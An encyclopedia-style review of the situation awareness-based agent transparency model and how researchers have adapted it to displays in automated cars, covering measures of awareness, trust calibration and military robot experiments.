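# Situation awareness-based agent transparency in automated vehicle displays

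## What a driver needs to know when the car drives itself

Situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) is a model for deciding what an automated machine should show the person who works with it. Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it for military robots in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Researchers have since used it to design displays for automated cars, including dashboard screens, windshield graphics and spoken messages. A car that steers and brakes for itself can show its occupants which pedestrians its sensors have detected, why it is slowing and where it is about to turn. How much of this occupants need to know depends on what they still have to do.

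### Supervisor, standby driver, passenger

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, is the usual way to describe that division of labour. It grades driving automation from 0, where a human does everything, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere a human reasonably could. The grade applies to the feature in use, not the car, so the same car may run at automation level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. Automation levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for displays because each gives the human a quite different job.

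At automation level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the human supervises. The system cannot recognise every event, so the driver has to watch the road and step in without waiting for a warning. SAE (2022) says that people supervising such a system are driving, even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Some very capable systems are still level 2. In November 2026, DeMattia described a Mercedes system that drives through city streets from starting point to destination but still requires the driver to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel (*Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

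At automation level 3, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver doesn't have to supervise and may do something else, such as read, but must be ready to resume control when the car issues a takeover request. SAE International requires the request to come early enough for the driver to respond. It also expects the driver to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request. Carmakers are still bringing level 3 cars to market. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that Volkswagen had started tests in Hefei.

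At automation level 4, the car also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, and the human is a passenger. A system that works only on motorways may prompt the passenger to resume driving before the exit, but if the passenger is asleep, the car will bring itself to a safe stop. The car may also delay a passenger's request to switch the automation off. Driverless taxis are the familiar example, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, listed a newly opened service on the Las Vegas Strip among the industry's developments that December.

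Suppose a display draws a box around every pedestrian the car has detected. The supervisor most needs to notice a pedestrian without a box, since a missing box may be a reason to brake immediately. The standby driver, who is reading a novel, sees no boxes until the takeover request arrives, and then has a few seconds to find the hazard that prompted it. A street full of boxes may then be visual clutter (more elements than the driver can read in time). The passenger may worry about a missing box but can do little about it, so the boxes mainly affect comfort and the decision to ride again. A good result in one of these roles therefore does not carry over to the others. A display that reassures passengers at automation level 4 could do real harm at level 2, where a reassured driver may stop watching.

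### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what happens next. These three stages come from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. For example, a driver perceives a bus at a stop with its indicator flashing and understands that it is about to pull out. The driver then anticipates that the bus will be in the lane in about three seconds, and that the car will have to slow down or move over.

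*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, notes that situation awareness has no agreed operational definition and that some critics regard it as a mere label for a mixture of mental activities. Two studies can therefore both report better situation awareness but have measured different things.

The most thoroughly tested measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Endsley gave instructions for it in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The experimenter freezes the simulator at a random moment, hides the displays and asks questions that cover all three stages. The experimenter might ask a driver whether anything is in the left lane, whether the vehicle ahead is braking, and whether the driver will soon have to change lanes. The experimenter marks each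 answer right or wrong against the simulator's record and counts unanswered questions as wrong. The questions should be a random sample from everything the person needs to know. Otherwise participants learn what will be asked and shift their attention towards it, which can look like an improvement.

Freezing the task, as SAGAT does, could disturb it. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions, some with a freeze and some in which a freeze was possible but did not happen, and found no significant effect on aircraft shot down or lost. Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Moens and colleagues found that later reviews were still divided. They nonetheless recommend SAGAT as best practice. It detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the procedure properly. Driving researchers still use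 it. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025) found that the display that produced the most accurate answers in simple scenarios had no significant advantage in scenarios of medium complexity. A claim that a display improves awareness therefore needs to specify the traffic conditions.

The cheaper alternative is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that drivers fill in after the drive. They rate, from 1 to 7, the demands on their attention, the attention they had to spare and how well they understood the situation. The usual overall score is

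understanding − (demand − supply).

The SART score therefore includes a kind of workload rating. Moens and colleagues report that SART correlates with a standard workload scale, while most studies find no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT. People who performed well also tend to rate their awareness higher afterwards, regardless of how aware they were at the time. SART is best read as a measure of how aware drivers felt, which is useful to know, but drivers can feel fully informed while misunderstanding the situation.

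Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. A standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Any study of displays should consider workload because extra information takes effort to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, though they thought a machine could offset part of the rise by doing calculations for the operator. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people ran an inspection with unmanned vehicles, and their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. A display meant to raise awareness could therefore, in principle, lower it by adding to workload.

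Takeover measures assess what drivers do. Takeover time usually runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover quality is how well the manoeuvre went, judged for example by how close the car came to an obstacle or how sharply it swerved. Researchers need both, because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and steer into the next lane without looking. In a typical set-up, from *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024), participants played Tetris in a simulated car at automation level 3 until a voice said "Takeover". They then had seven seconds to respond before the car made an emergency stop.

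Gaze is the hardest measure to interpret. An eye tracker records where a driver looks and for how long without interrupting them, but looking is only the perceiving stage of awareness. A long look at the road may also be a sign of distrust, which is how Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) interpreted it in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, a simulator study of 30 drivers. Sensor data also has to be compared with some other measure of awareness. Avetisyan and colleagues trained a computer model to predict drivers' own ratings of their awareness, given every 30 seconds, from eye movements, heart rate, skin response and driver characteristics. Its estimates correlated with those ratings at 0.78, but the model, like the ratings, measures how aware drivers feel.

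### Trust that fits the car

Most of this research defines trust as the attitude that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people how much they agree with a set of statements, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is what people then do, such as leaving the car in control. The two often go together, but they are measured separately, and reliance can be harder to interpret. Petersen and colleagues counted a longer wait before taking over as a sign of trust. In their simulator, a longer wait also reduced the safety margin by bringing the car closer to a stopped vehicle, and they deducted points from any driver who came within 250 feet of one.

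A driver's trust in a system should match the system's reliability, so more trust is not always better. This match is called trust calibration. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. The same person can do both in the same car. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, asked three engineers how reliably the automated car they were developing would handle nine urban situations, then asked 62 people in a simulator how sure they were that the car could cope with each. The participants trusted the car less than the engineers' ratings warranted in three situations, including a crosswalk, and more than they warranted in two, including an uphill stretch where oncoming traffic could appear from a blind spot. The reliability ratings were three people's opinions of an unfinished vehicle,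 so the particular mismatches deserve little weight. The design is still instructive because it compares trust with an estimate of reliability, which a trust questionnaire alone cannot do.

Chen and colleagues offer a stricter test, based on decisions. Their usage matrix crosses two facts: whether the automation was right, and whether the human accepted or overrode what it did. In a car, accepting means leaving the automation in control, and overriding means braking or steering. Accepting a correct action is proper use, and overriding a wrong one is proper disuse. Both indicate calibrated trust. To override a correct action is disuse, a symptom of undertrust, and to accept a wrong one is misuse, a symptom of overtrust. (The matrix has one more entry, for a human who overrides a wrong action with another wrong action. The example below leaves it out.)

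In an invented example of how the matrix works, a car meets 20 events on a drive, such as merges and crossings, and handles 16 of them correctly. One driver makes the trip with display A and accepts everything the car does. Another uses display B, accepts 15 of the 16 correct actions and 1 of the 4 wrong ones, and overrides the rest.

| The car is | The driver | Name in the matrix | Display A | Display B |
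|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | proper use | 16 | 15 |
| right | overrides | disuse | 0 | 1 |
| wrong | accepts | misuse | 4 | 1 |
| wrong | overrides | proper disuse | 0 | 3 |

Suppose that on the questionnaire, the driver with display A rates trust in the car at 6 out of 7, and the driver with display B rates it at 5. In the matrix, the driver with A made 16 sound decisions out of 20, and the driver with B made 18. Those totals understate the difference. The driver with A accepted every action, whether the car was right or wrong, while the driver with B accepted 94% of the correct actions and 25% of the wrong ones.

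The driver with B accepted 16 of the 20 actions, exactly as many as the car got right. Matching that number isn't enough, because a driver who accepted 16 at random would let through 3.2 of the 4 errors on average. The driver with B did better by overriding three of the errors and only one correct action. B is the better display unless a needless takeover is more than three times as bad as an accepted error, and on a road the accepted error is usually worse.

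Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people should trust a system less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. There is some evidence of this in cars. Walker and colleagues describe a 2013 simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who could see a seven-bar gauge of the car's ability to keep driving trusted the car less than drivers without the gauge, and took back control faster when they had to.

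Without its four errors, the example resembles any experiment in which the simulated car never makes a mistake. The driver with A accepts all 16 actions and the driver with B accepts 15. Display A scores higher on trust and reliance, and the table rows where its weakness appeared are empty. Such an experiment can still detect undertrust, because overriding a faultless car is disuse, but it cannot distinguish a driver with calibrated trust from one who would accept anything.

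Test drives need to include errors by the car, but a few errors provide little data. Avetisyan and colleagues designed one drive to include errors, in which the car issued one unnecessary takeover request and missed one real hazard. With only one missed hazard, an individual driver's rate of accepting that kind of error can only be 0% or 100%, and a finer estimate requires pooling many drivers.

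## The three-level transparency model and its translation to a car

To override a car's errors without disturbing its correct actions, a driver has to be able to tell the two apart in time. The SAT model is a proposal about what information would help. Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface allows an operator to understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent is software or a robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, so an automated car counts as one. Accurate sensor readings that no driver can interpret add nothing to transparency under this definition.

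### What each level contains

Transparency level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it intends or proposes. For instance, planning software for uncrewed vehicles can draw a proposed route on a map as a dashed line and make the line solid once the operator confirms the route.

Transparency level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints on the agent and the possibilities its surroundings offer. For example, an agent might send a distant vehicle to a target instead of the nearest one. If the display shows vehicles whose equipment doesn't suit the task as fainter icons, the operator can quickly see why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

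Transparency level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, including the consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are.

The three levels follow Endsley's three stages of situation awareness, but they describe what a person has to know about the agent rather than about the whole situation. A driver may know exactly where a cyclist is, for example, and still have no idea whether the car is going to overtake or wait.

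The model also draws on the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff set out in 1995. It describes an agent by what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plan it has committed to. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a later guide from the same Army laboratory, places desires and intentions at transparency level 1 and beliefs at level 2. A car's desire might be to reach the next junction, its intention to change lanes, and its belief that the truck ahead is stationary.

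The model also draws on the work of the human-factors researcher John Lee, who argued that people base their trust in automation on its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designer built the system to do. Process concerns whether the system's algorithm suits the task. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable the system is. Lee wanted displays to show all three, and their history, in a simplified form.

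The levels overlap slightly even in the original model. Chen and colleagues list an agent's performance history under both transparency levels 2 and 3.

### Levels that need not stack, and trust that may fall

Endsley's stages build on one another. A driver who hasn't noticed a bus, for example, cannot anticipate that it will pull out. Chen and colleagues treat the transparency levels as different aspects of the agent, which need not build on one another. They suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3), and that the reasons can come later.

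Researchers were slow to test transparency levels 1 and 3 without level 2. The Army laboratory mostly compared level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. In *The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance*, Li and colleagues (2024) describe their experiment, in a simulated car at automation level 4, as the first to test how combining transparency levels 1 and 3 affects trust and reliance. *Investigating impact of situation awareness-based displays of semi-autonomous driving in urgent situations* (2024) provides some related evidence. It found that displays that supported prediction improved awareness more than other displays as the situation became more urgent. This result supports showing projections in urgent situations, but it doesn't establish that drivers can do without reasons.

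Chen and colleagues' point that transparency should lower trust in an unreliable system is also often overlooked. A display that reveals a car's weakness at unmarked junctions has worked if drivers then trust the car less.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) complicate this in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, writing that transparency can also raise trust in less reliable automation because people come to trust an agent's ability to recognise its own limits. The two claims are compatible if trust in a particular action is separate from trust in the agent's warnings. A driver might distrust the car at an unmarked junction but feel comfortable with it elsewhere because it flags such junctions. A single trust score at the end of the drive would mix the two attitudes.

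Driving researchers often treat higher trust as the aim. Li and colleagues predicted that people with more transparent displays would trust and rely on the car more, and they describe greater trust and better collaboration as the ultimate goal of research on the model. Their simulated car could handle the hazard by itself, so the experiment could reveal undertrust but not overtrust.

### Keeping the workload down

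Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the extra workload of a fuller display. The software can do calculations such as projections, and the display can combine several pieces of information in one graphic, an idea they take from Lee. They describe a fuel gauge made of small blocks, with a different coloured set for each plan. If a new plan would use too much fuel, its blocks cross a red line. The operator can see the plan, the constraint and the outcome together without doing any subtraction.

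Cha and colleagues list two established principles of display design. A good predictive display replaces a demanding mental task with an easier perceptual one, and information that people have to combine should be displayed close together. More information could therefore reduce workload if it spares the driver a calculation or a search.

Hou and Deng (2024), in *Optimizing Human-Machine Interface Design Through Information Transparency in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found this kind of pattern in a driving simulator. When participants had to brake for a hazard, average workload was 7.68 with basic driving information alone and 7.46 with a risk warning added. It fell to 6.61 when the display also gave braking advice, then rose to 7.75 when it added step-by-step instructions. Workload was also lowest with an intermediate amount of information in a lane-changing task and an overtaking task.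 The paper reports 16 participants in one place and 32 in another, and each group had four people, so the curve is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that useful advice can save more effort than it takes to read.

### What changed in 2018

The 2018 revision kept the content of the three levels but called them independent, a stronger term than the original used. Its main addition was two-way communication. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) points out that the original model covered what the operator could learn about the agent but not what the agent needed to learn in return.

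Some of the new material came from Joseph Lyons, who had proposed a rival way of organising transparency. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) explains that Lyons distinguished information about the robot from information about what the robot has perceived of the human, such as the operator's state or the division of tasks. In a car, the second kind might be a symbol showing that the car has detected the driver looking at a phone, or a reminder of who is responsible for steering.

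The human can also correct the agent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the example of a planner that shows the three constraints it is working under. An operator with better information can then tell it to ignore one of them. Similarly, a car might take a detour that looks odd to its passenger. If the car showed that it was avoiding a closed road, the passenger might tell it that the road had reopened.

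The revised model, called the Dynamic SAT model, also describes how the levels affect one another inside the agent. In one example, an autonomous vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Choosing the tree determines which obstacles matter and what the vehicle predicts. On the way it meets an obstruction, so its prediction changes. It later uses that experience to plan a clear route to the sign, but gets stuck in mud. It detects that its progress doesn't match its prediction and adopts the new goal of getting out. A display designer therefore has to make the three levels change together, because an arrow for the new plan beside a prediction left over from the old one would mislead the driver.

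The car displays in the rest of this section nevertheless run one way, from the car to the human.

### A display for a stopped truck

A scenario from Li and colleagues' experiment can illustrate the model. An automated car is travelling at 78 km/h behind another vehicle, which changes lanes and reveals a truck standing diagonally across the road. Li and colleagues based the event on a real collision, in which an automated car stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck. In the experiment, the truck is 130 metres away in the more urgent version, which leaves 6 seconds at 78 km/h, and 260 metres away in the less urgent version, which leaves 12.

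The following display is an invented example for the 130-metre version. The car plans to slow steadily to 60 km/h and pass the truck in the left lane.

At transparency level 1, the display needs only an arrow bending into the left lane and the words "Slowing to 60, moving left", without a picture of the truck. A driver who looks up from a book learns what the car is about to do, but not whether it is avoiding a hazard or following the route.

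Transparency level 2 shows why the car is going to move by adding an outline around the truck and the words "Stopped truck in lane". It should also show any constraint that affects the plan, such as a van coming up in the left lane that forces the car to wait two seconds before it moves across. During those two seconds the car heads straight for the truck, and a driver who doesn't know about the van might well seize the wheel and steer into it. A marker on the van shows the driver why the car hasn't moved yet.

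Transparency level 3 adds a faint image of the car alongside the truck, with the words "Passing in 7 seconds, gap 1 metre". The software calculates the time from the average speed. Slowing steadily from 78 to 60 km/h gives an average of 69 km/h, or about 19.2 metres per second, so 130 metres takes roughly 6.8 seconds.

The one-metre gap is too precise, however. The truck is at an angle and the car's sensors cannot detect its far corner, so the real gap might be anything from 0.6 to 1.4 metres. The original model includes this uncertainty as part of the projection. The designer could show the uncertainty as a shaded band between the car and the truck, wide enough to cover the possible positions of the hidden corner.

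A band probably shows uncertainty better than a percentage. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics because people misjudge probabilities, especially extreme ones. An increase from 95% to 99% in the chance of getting past safely looks small, but it cuts the chance of a collision from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. They describe an air traffic control experiment in which drawing the uncertainty around an aircraft's predicted speed and heading worked better than giving a single probability. But adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy in that experiment, so the faint image of the car would be justified only if testing showed that it helped.

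Their suggestion that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure transfers less easily to a car. They reason that people tend to gamble when trying to avoid a loss. But a driver supervising level 2 automation has to notice when the plan might fail, and "95% safe" seems a poor way to prompt that.

Uncertainty can also arise before the projection. The car may be unable to determine whether the object is a truck or an overhead sign, or whether the van will slow down. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to decide whether a symbol was a hostile skull or a friendly dove. Those who saw only a degraded image did better than those who also saw numerical probabilities. Similarly, the car could draw a blurred outline around an object it has not confidently identified.

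That blurred outline is harder to assign to a level. One of the Army's displays, for a robot that carried supplies for soldiers, showed uncertainty as haloes around icons for things the robot had perceived. The researchers treated the haloes as a separate addition after transparency level 3. *Designing transparency for automated driving* instead treats the system's uncertainty as the transparency information itself, which the car conveys through ambient light.

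Three captions are too many for a driver to read in 6 seconds. The designer could drop most of the words and draw a single path that starts at the car, bends around the outlined truck and ends at the faint image with its shaded band. This uses both remedies for workload, but it makes transparency level 2 hard to remove. If the designer deletes the outline to save time, the path still bends, and a driver can easily guess why. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their screen with levels 1 and 3 looked quite similar to their screen with all three, which they attribute to the simplicity of the event. A more complicated reason, such as the approaching van, would be harder to infer from the path.

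### How driving studies changed the levels

In this display, "Stopped truck in lane" is a reason for the car's action, so it belongs to transparency level 2. The designers of many car displays would put it first, because they start with what the sensors have detected.

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) bases its three levels of explanation directly on Endsley's stages. The levels are cumulative by design, as Endsley's are. At the first level, the driver learns which feature of the surroundings the car used to make its decision. The second adds how the car interpreted that feature and how the feature influenced the car's behaviour. The third adds what would happen if the car did not act that way, for example that it would hit a truck. This justifies the manoeuvre, so it is close to a reason in the original model, but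 it doesn't tell the driver how the manoeuvre will turn out.

The boundary was already unclear in the Army's own work, where the supply robot's display for transparency level 1 included the robot's current goal as well as its perception of its surroundings and human teammates.

*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) takes its three categories from the way engineers divide up a car's software. Its windshield graphics for situation detection colour pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signs yellow. For situation prediction, a circle above each person is dark blue if the car predicts they will cross, light blue if it predicts they will stay on the pavement and yellow if their intention is unclear. Arrows show the likely paths of other vehicles and shade from blue to pink as the prediction becomes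 less certain. For maneuver planning, arrows of the same kind show the car's own path.

These categories don't correspond one to one with the transparency levels. The planned path comes last in the software, but it is an intended action, so it belongs mostly at transparency level 1. A prediction that a pedestrian will cross looks like transparency level 3 because it concerns the future, but it is also the car's reason for braking, which is transparency level 2. Uncertainty can appear in all three categories, though for detection the only sign of it is a missing colour.

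*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, August 2026), a study of takeover requests, changes the SAT model in another way, recasting its levels as what, why and how. (Neither Chen is the Army researcher.) Its example messages are "Please take over", "Vehicle breakdown ahead" and "Please change lanes to the right". The last corresponds to projection in the paper's scheme, although it is a recommendation, and the original model places an agent's proposed actions at transparency level 1. There is a practical reason for the change, since a car that is handing over control will not carry out the manoeuvre and a driver with seven seconds needs to know what to do, but an instruction to move right leaves out what the driver will find there.

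Hou and Deng adapted Lyons's categories into four steps, the last two of which are also advice to the driver. The table compares the schemes and shows where the message "Stopped truck ahead" would fall in each.

| Source | First level | Second level | Third level | "Stopped truck ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2014 | State, goals and intended action | Reasons and constraints | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | Second |
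| Li and colleagues, 2024 | The car's action | Reason for the action | Projection of the event | Second |
| Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022 | What the car perceived | How the car interpreted it and how that affected its behaviour | What would happen if the car did not act that way | First |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | Detected objects | Predicted movements of other road users | The car's planned path | First |
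| Chen, Li and Chen, 2026 | Request to take over | Cause of the request | Recommended manoeuvre | Second |
| Hou and Deng, 2024 | Basic driving information | Risk warning | Advice, then a fourth step with the procedure | Second |

Displays labelled with Endsley's stages can also seem closer to the SAT model than they are. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a simulator study at automation level 2, used a windshield display with perception-level and projection-level information to help drivers when the automation failed without warning. These labels resemble transparency levels 1 and 3, but perceiving the road is different from knowing the car's intended action, so the study does not directly test the 2014 suggestion.

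The differences matter most when a study reports the effect of adding a level. Two experiments could both find that trust rises when transparency level 2 is added to level 1. In the first, drivers initially see "Moving left", and level 2 adds "Stopped truck ahead". In the second, the order is reversed. Both groups end up with the same two messages, but the first experiment measures the effect of giving a reason to drivers who already know the action. The second measures the effect of giving the action to drivers who already know about the truck, so an average of the two results would not describe either effect.

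One study may also show its second level alone, while another shows it together with the first. The driver's task may differ too. Anyone comparing results for "level 2" has to check the actual messages and pictures, what the comparison group could already see, and what the driver was supposed to do with the information.

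## The first tests of the model, on military robots

The Army laboratory soon tested the model on simulated robots. In some experiments people only watched a robot, while in others they decided whether to accept an agent's plan. More detailed displays helped people decide about plans, up to a point. It is much less certain that they helped people who were only watching.

### Watching a supply robot

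In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested displays for a robot that accompanies foot soldiers. In the experiment, the robot was an icon moving along a fixed route on a map, and 45 university students monitored its status.

Three groups of 15 students each used a different display. The first display covered transparency level 1, with four icons for the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical condition and communications that changed between green, yellow and red. The second added level 2, with coloured zones that could explain a change, such as rough ground or enemy jamming. The third added level 3, with a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and fainter colours for uncertain zones.

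The students answered the same eight questions repeatedly over six scenarios. Boyce and colleagues compared all three groups on four of the questions, on which the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed significantly on the four questions taken together (p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons showed no significant difference on any individual question. On a wider set of six questions, the groups with the second and third displays were practically indistinguishable (p = 0.978).

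On one of the remaining questions, which asked why a resource had fallen, students with the first display scored 31%, while the other two groups scored 86% and 79%. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the three-way comparison as unfair because the first display didn't contain the answer.

Trust rose over the session only in the group with the second display, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a questionnaire. It fell from 54.6 to 52.7 with the first display and from 61.5 to 60.1 with the third. This pattern was barely significant (p = 0.045), and a second trust questionnaire did not show it. The groups with the second and third displays also finished within a point of each other and differed mainly in their starting scores. The results are therefore weak evidence that giving reasons builds trust, and even weaker evidence that adding projections undermines it.

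The students' comments on the display may be more informative. Of the 15 who had all three levels, 12 said they found the current status icons useful, and the first group had those same icons. Nobody mentioned the forecasts or the marking of uncertain zones. Boyce and colleagues suggest that the forecast icons looked too much like the current status icons. They also say the experiment is best treated as a pilot, since each group had 15 people.

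A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues gave the model more support. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display while also watching the surroundings for threats. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people understood the robot's reasoning better with all three levels than with levels 1 and 2, and were better at predicting what would happen to the robot. Trust was also highest with all three levels. The fourth version added information about uncertainty, which improved neither awareness nor trust.

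The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasoning. Adding the robot's reasons to level 1 did not significantly improve that understanding, which fits the model poorly because transparency level 2 is meant to improve it. Understanding improved significantly only when the display also added projections.

### Choosing between plans

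Researchers can check whether people rely on an agent at the right times by having them accept or reject its plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) put participants in charge of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B. Outside information, such as an intelligence report, made Plan A the wrong choice in three of every eight missions.

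Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the agent's plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the third added uncertainties, such as the effect of fog on speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the rates at which participants accepted correct plans and rejected wrong ones. The last two columns of this table follow from those rates, given five correct plans and three wrong ones.

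| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Sound decisions out of 8 | Plans accepted out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

Participants accepted about five plans in eight with every display, but which plans they accepted changed. The share of wrong plans they accepted fell from 45% to 19%. Reasons helped participants both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones, while the information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong ones.

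Mercado and colleagues found that people became better at telling the agent's good plans from its bad ones, with no increase in workload or response time. That improvement is the best result from the model's early years. Trust in the agent's decisions was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although trust in its analysis of information did not change.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues repeated the task with a modified display in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), work they first presented in 2016. They separated projections from uncertainty, which the earlier experiment had combined. Performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues attributed the delay to reading the extra information. Every participant received at least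 the plan and the reasons, so the experiment cannot confirm that the reasons themselves help.

### When an extra detail undoes the benefit

In Wright, Chen and colleagues' *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested detours. They also watched for threats and answered messages from their commanders. One group received only the suggestion. A second also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received the reason and the age of the report it came from. The main interest was complacency, which here meant accepting a wrong suggestion.

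In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the detour. Those who received the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who received only the suggestion. Adding the report's age removed most of the improvement. The age was probably hard to use, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened.

Trust, however, was lowest in the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions and highest in the group that also knew the report's age.

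In the second experiment, participants could also see what lay along the detour, and reasons had little effect on complacency overall. But when RoboLeader gave reasons, people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency performed worse than people who had not, and the reasons seemed to hurt the complacency-prone group more than they helped the others.

The age of a report is a further detail about a reason, not a projection, so these experiments don't show that transparency level 3 is harmful. Bhaskara describes an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues that comes closer to showing harm. Participants planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, and used more fuel when the display showed the predicted consequences of each route than when it showed only reasons. Their battery use did not differ, so this result is also mixed.

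### Does transparency help consistently?

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers both the squad robot and the planning agent, and reports that team performance and trust calibration improved as transparency increased. The evidence on calibration has to come mainly from the planning task, because people watching the squad robot had no recommendation to accept or reject. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) gives a more cautious account, reporting that trust rose up to a point but no further when the display also showed uncertainty.

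Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, looked for a pattern across 17 suitable experiments from different fields. Just over half were military, and eight were based on the SAT model. Their overall conclusion was favourable, but it depended on the task.

When people responded to an agent's proposals, transparency tended to improve their decisions without adding to their workload. Response times rose in one study, fell in two and stayed the same in another. When people supervised automation and could step in, performance and awareness mostly improved too. The results were unclear when people only monitored the automation, partly because very few studies had measured performance. The two driving studies in the review belong to this last group, since their participants watched a self-driving car and never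 had to intervene.

Across all the tasks, only two experiments found an increase in workload. In one, participants looked longer at the squad robot's display as it showed more information, and in the other they had more text to read. Of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found no effect. In one of the nine, scores improved on SAGAT but not on SART, which could mean that people knew more without feeling better informed.

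*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports some of the most useful exceptions, from three experiments in a nuclear power plant simulator. According to a review by van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed operators responded faster and reported less workload when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled. In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Awareness and workload did not improve, and operators detected fewer problems in the plant. The reviewers suspect that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant. A dashboard screen could similarly draw a driver's attention away from the road.

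Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used students or other people without relevant expertise, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The statistical reporting was too uneven for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine the results into an average effect.

Rajabiyazdi (2023) attempted that calculation in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* and found much less encouraging results. She found 46 eligible experiments, but many were too different or too poorly reported to combine. In one analysis, described in her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she pooled ten experiments and could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. She concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a general principle.

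That does not show that transparency has no effect. An average from ten varied experiments can easily be uncertain, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or analysed trust, workload and awareness. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) drew on 81 studies and reached a more favourable conclusion, though Rajabiyazdi describes its statistical analysis as only partial.

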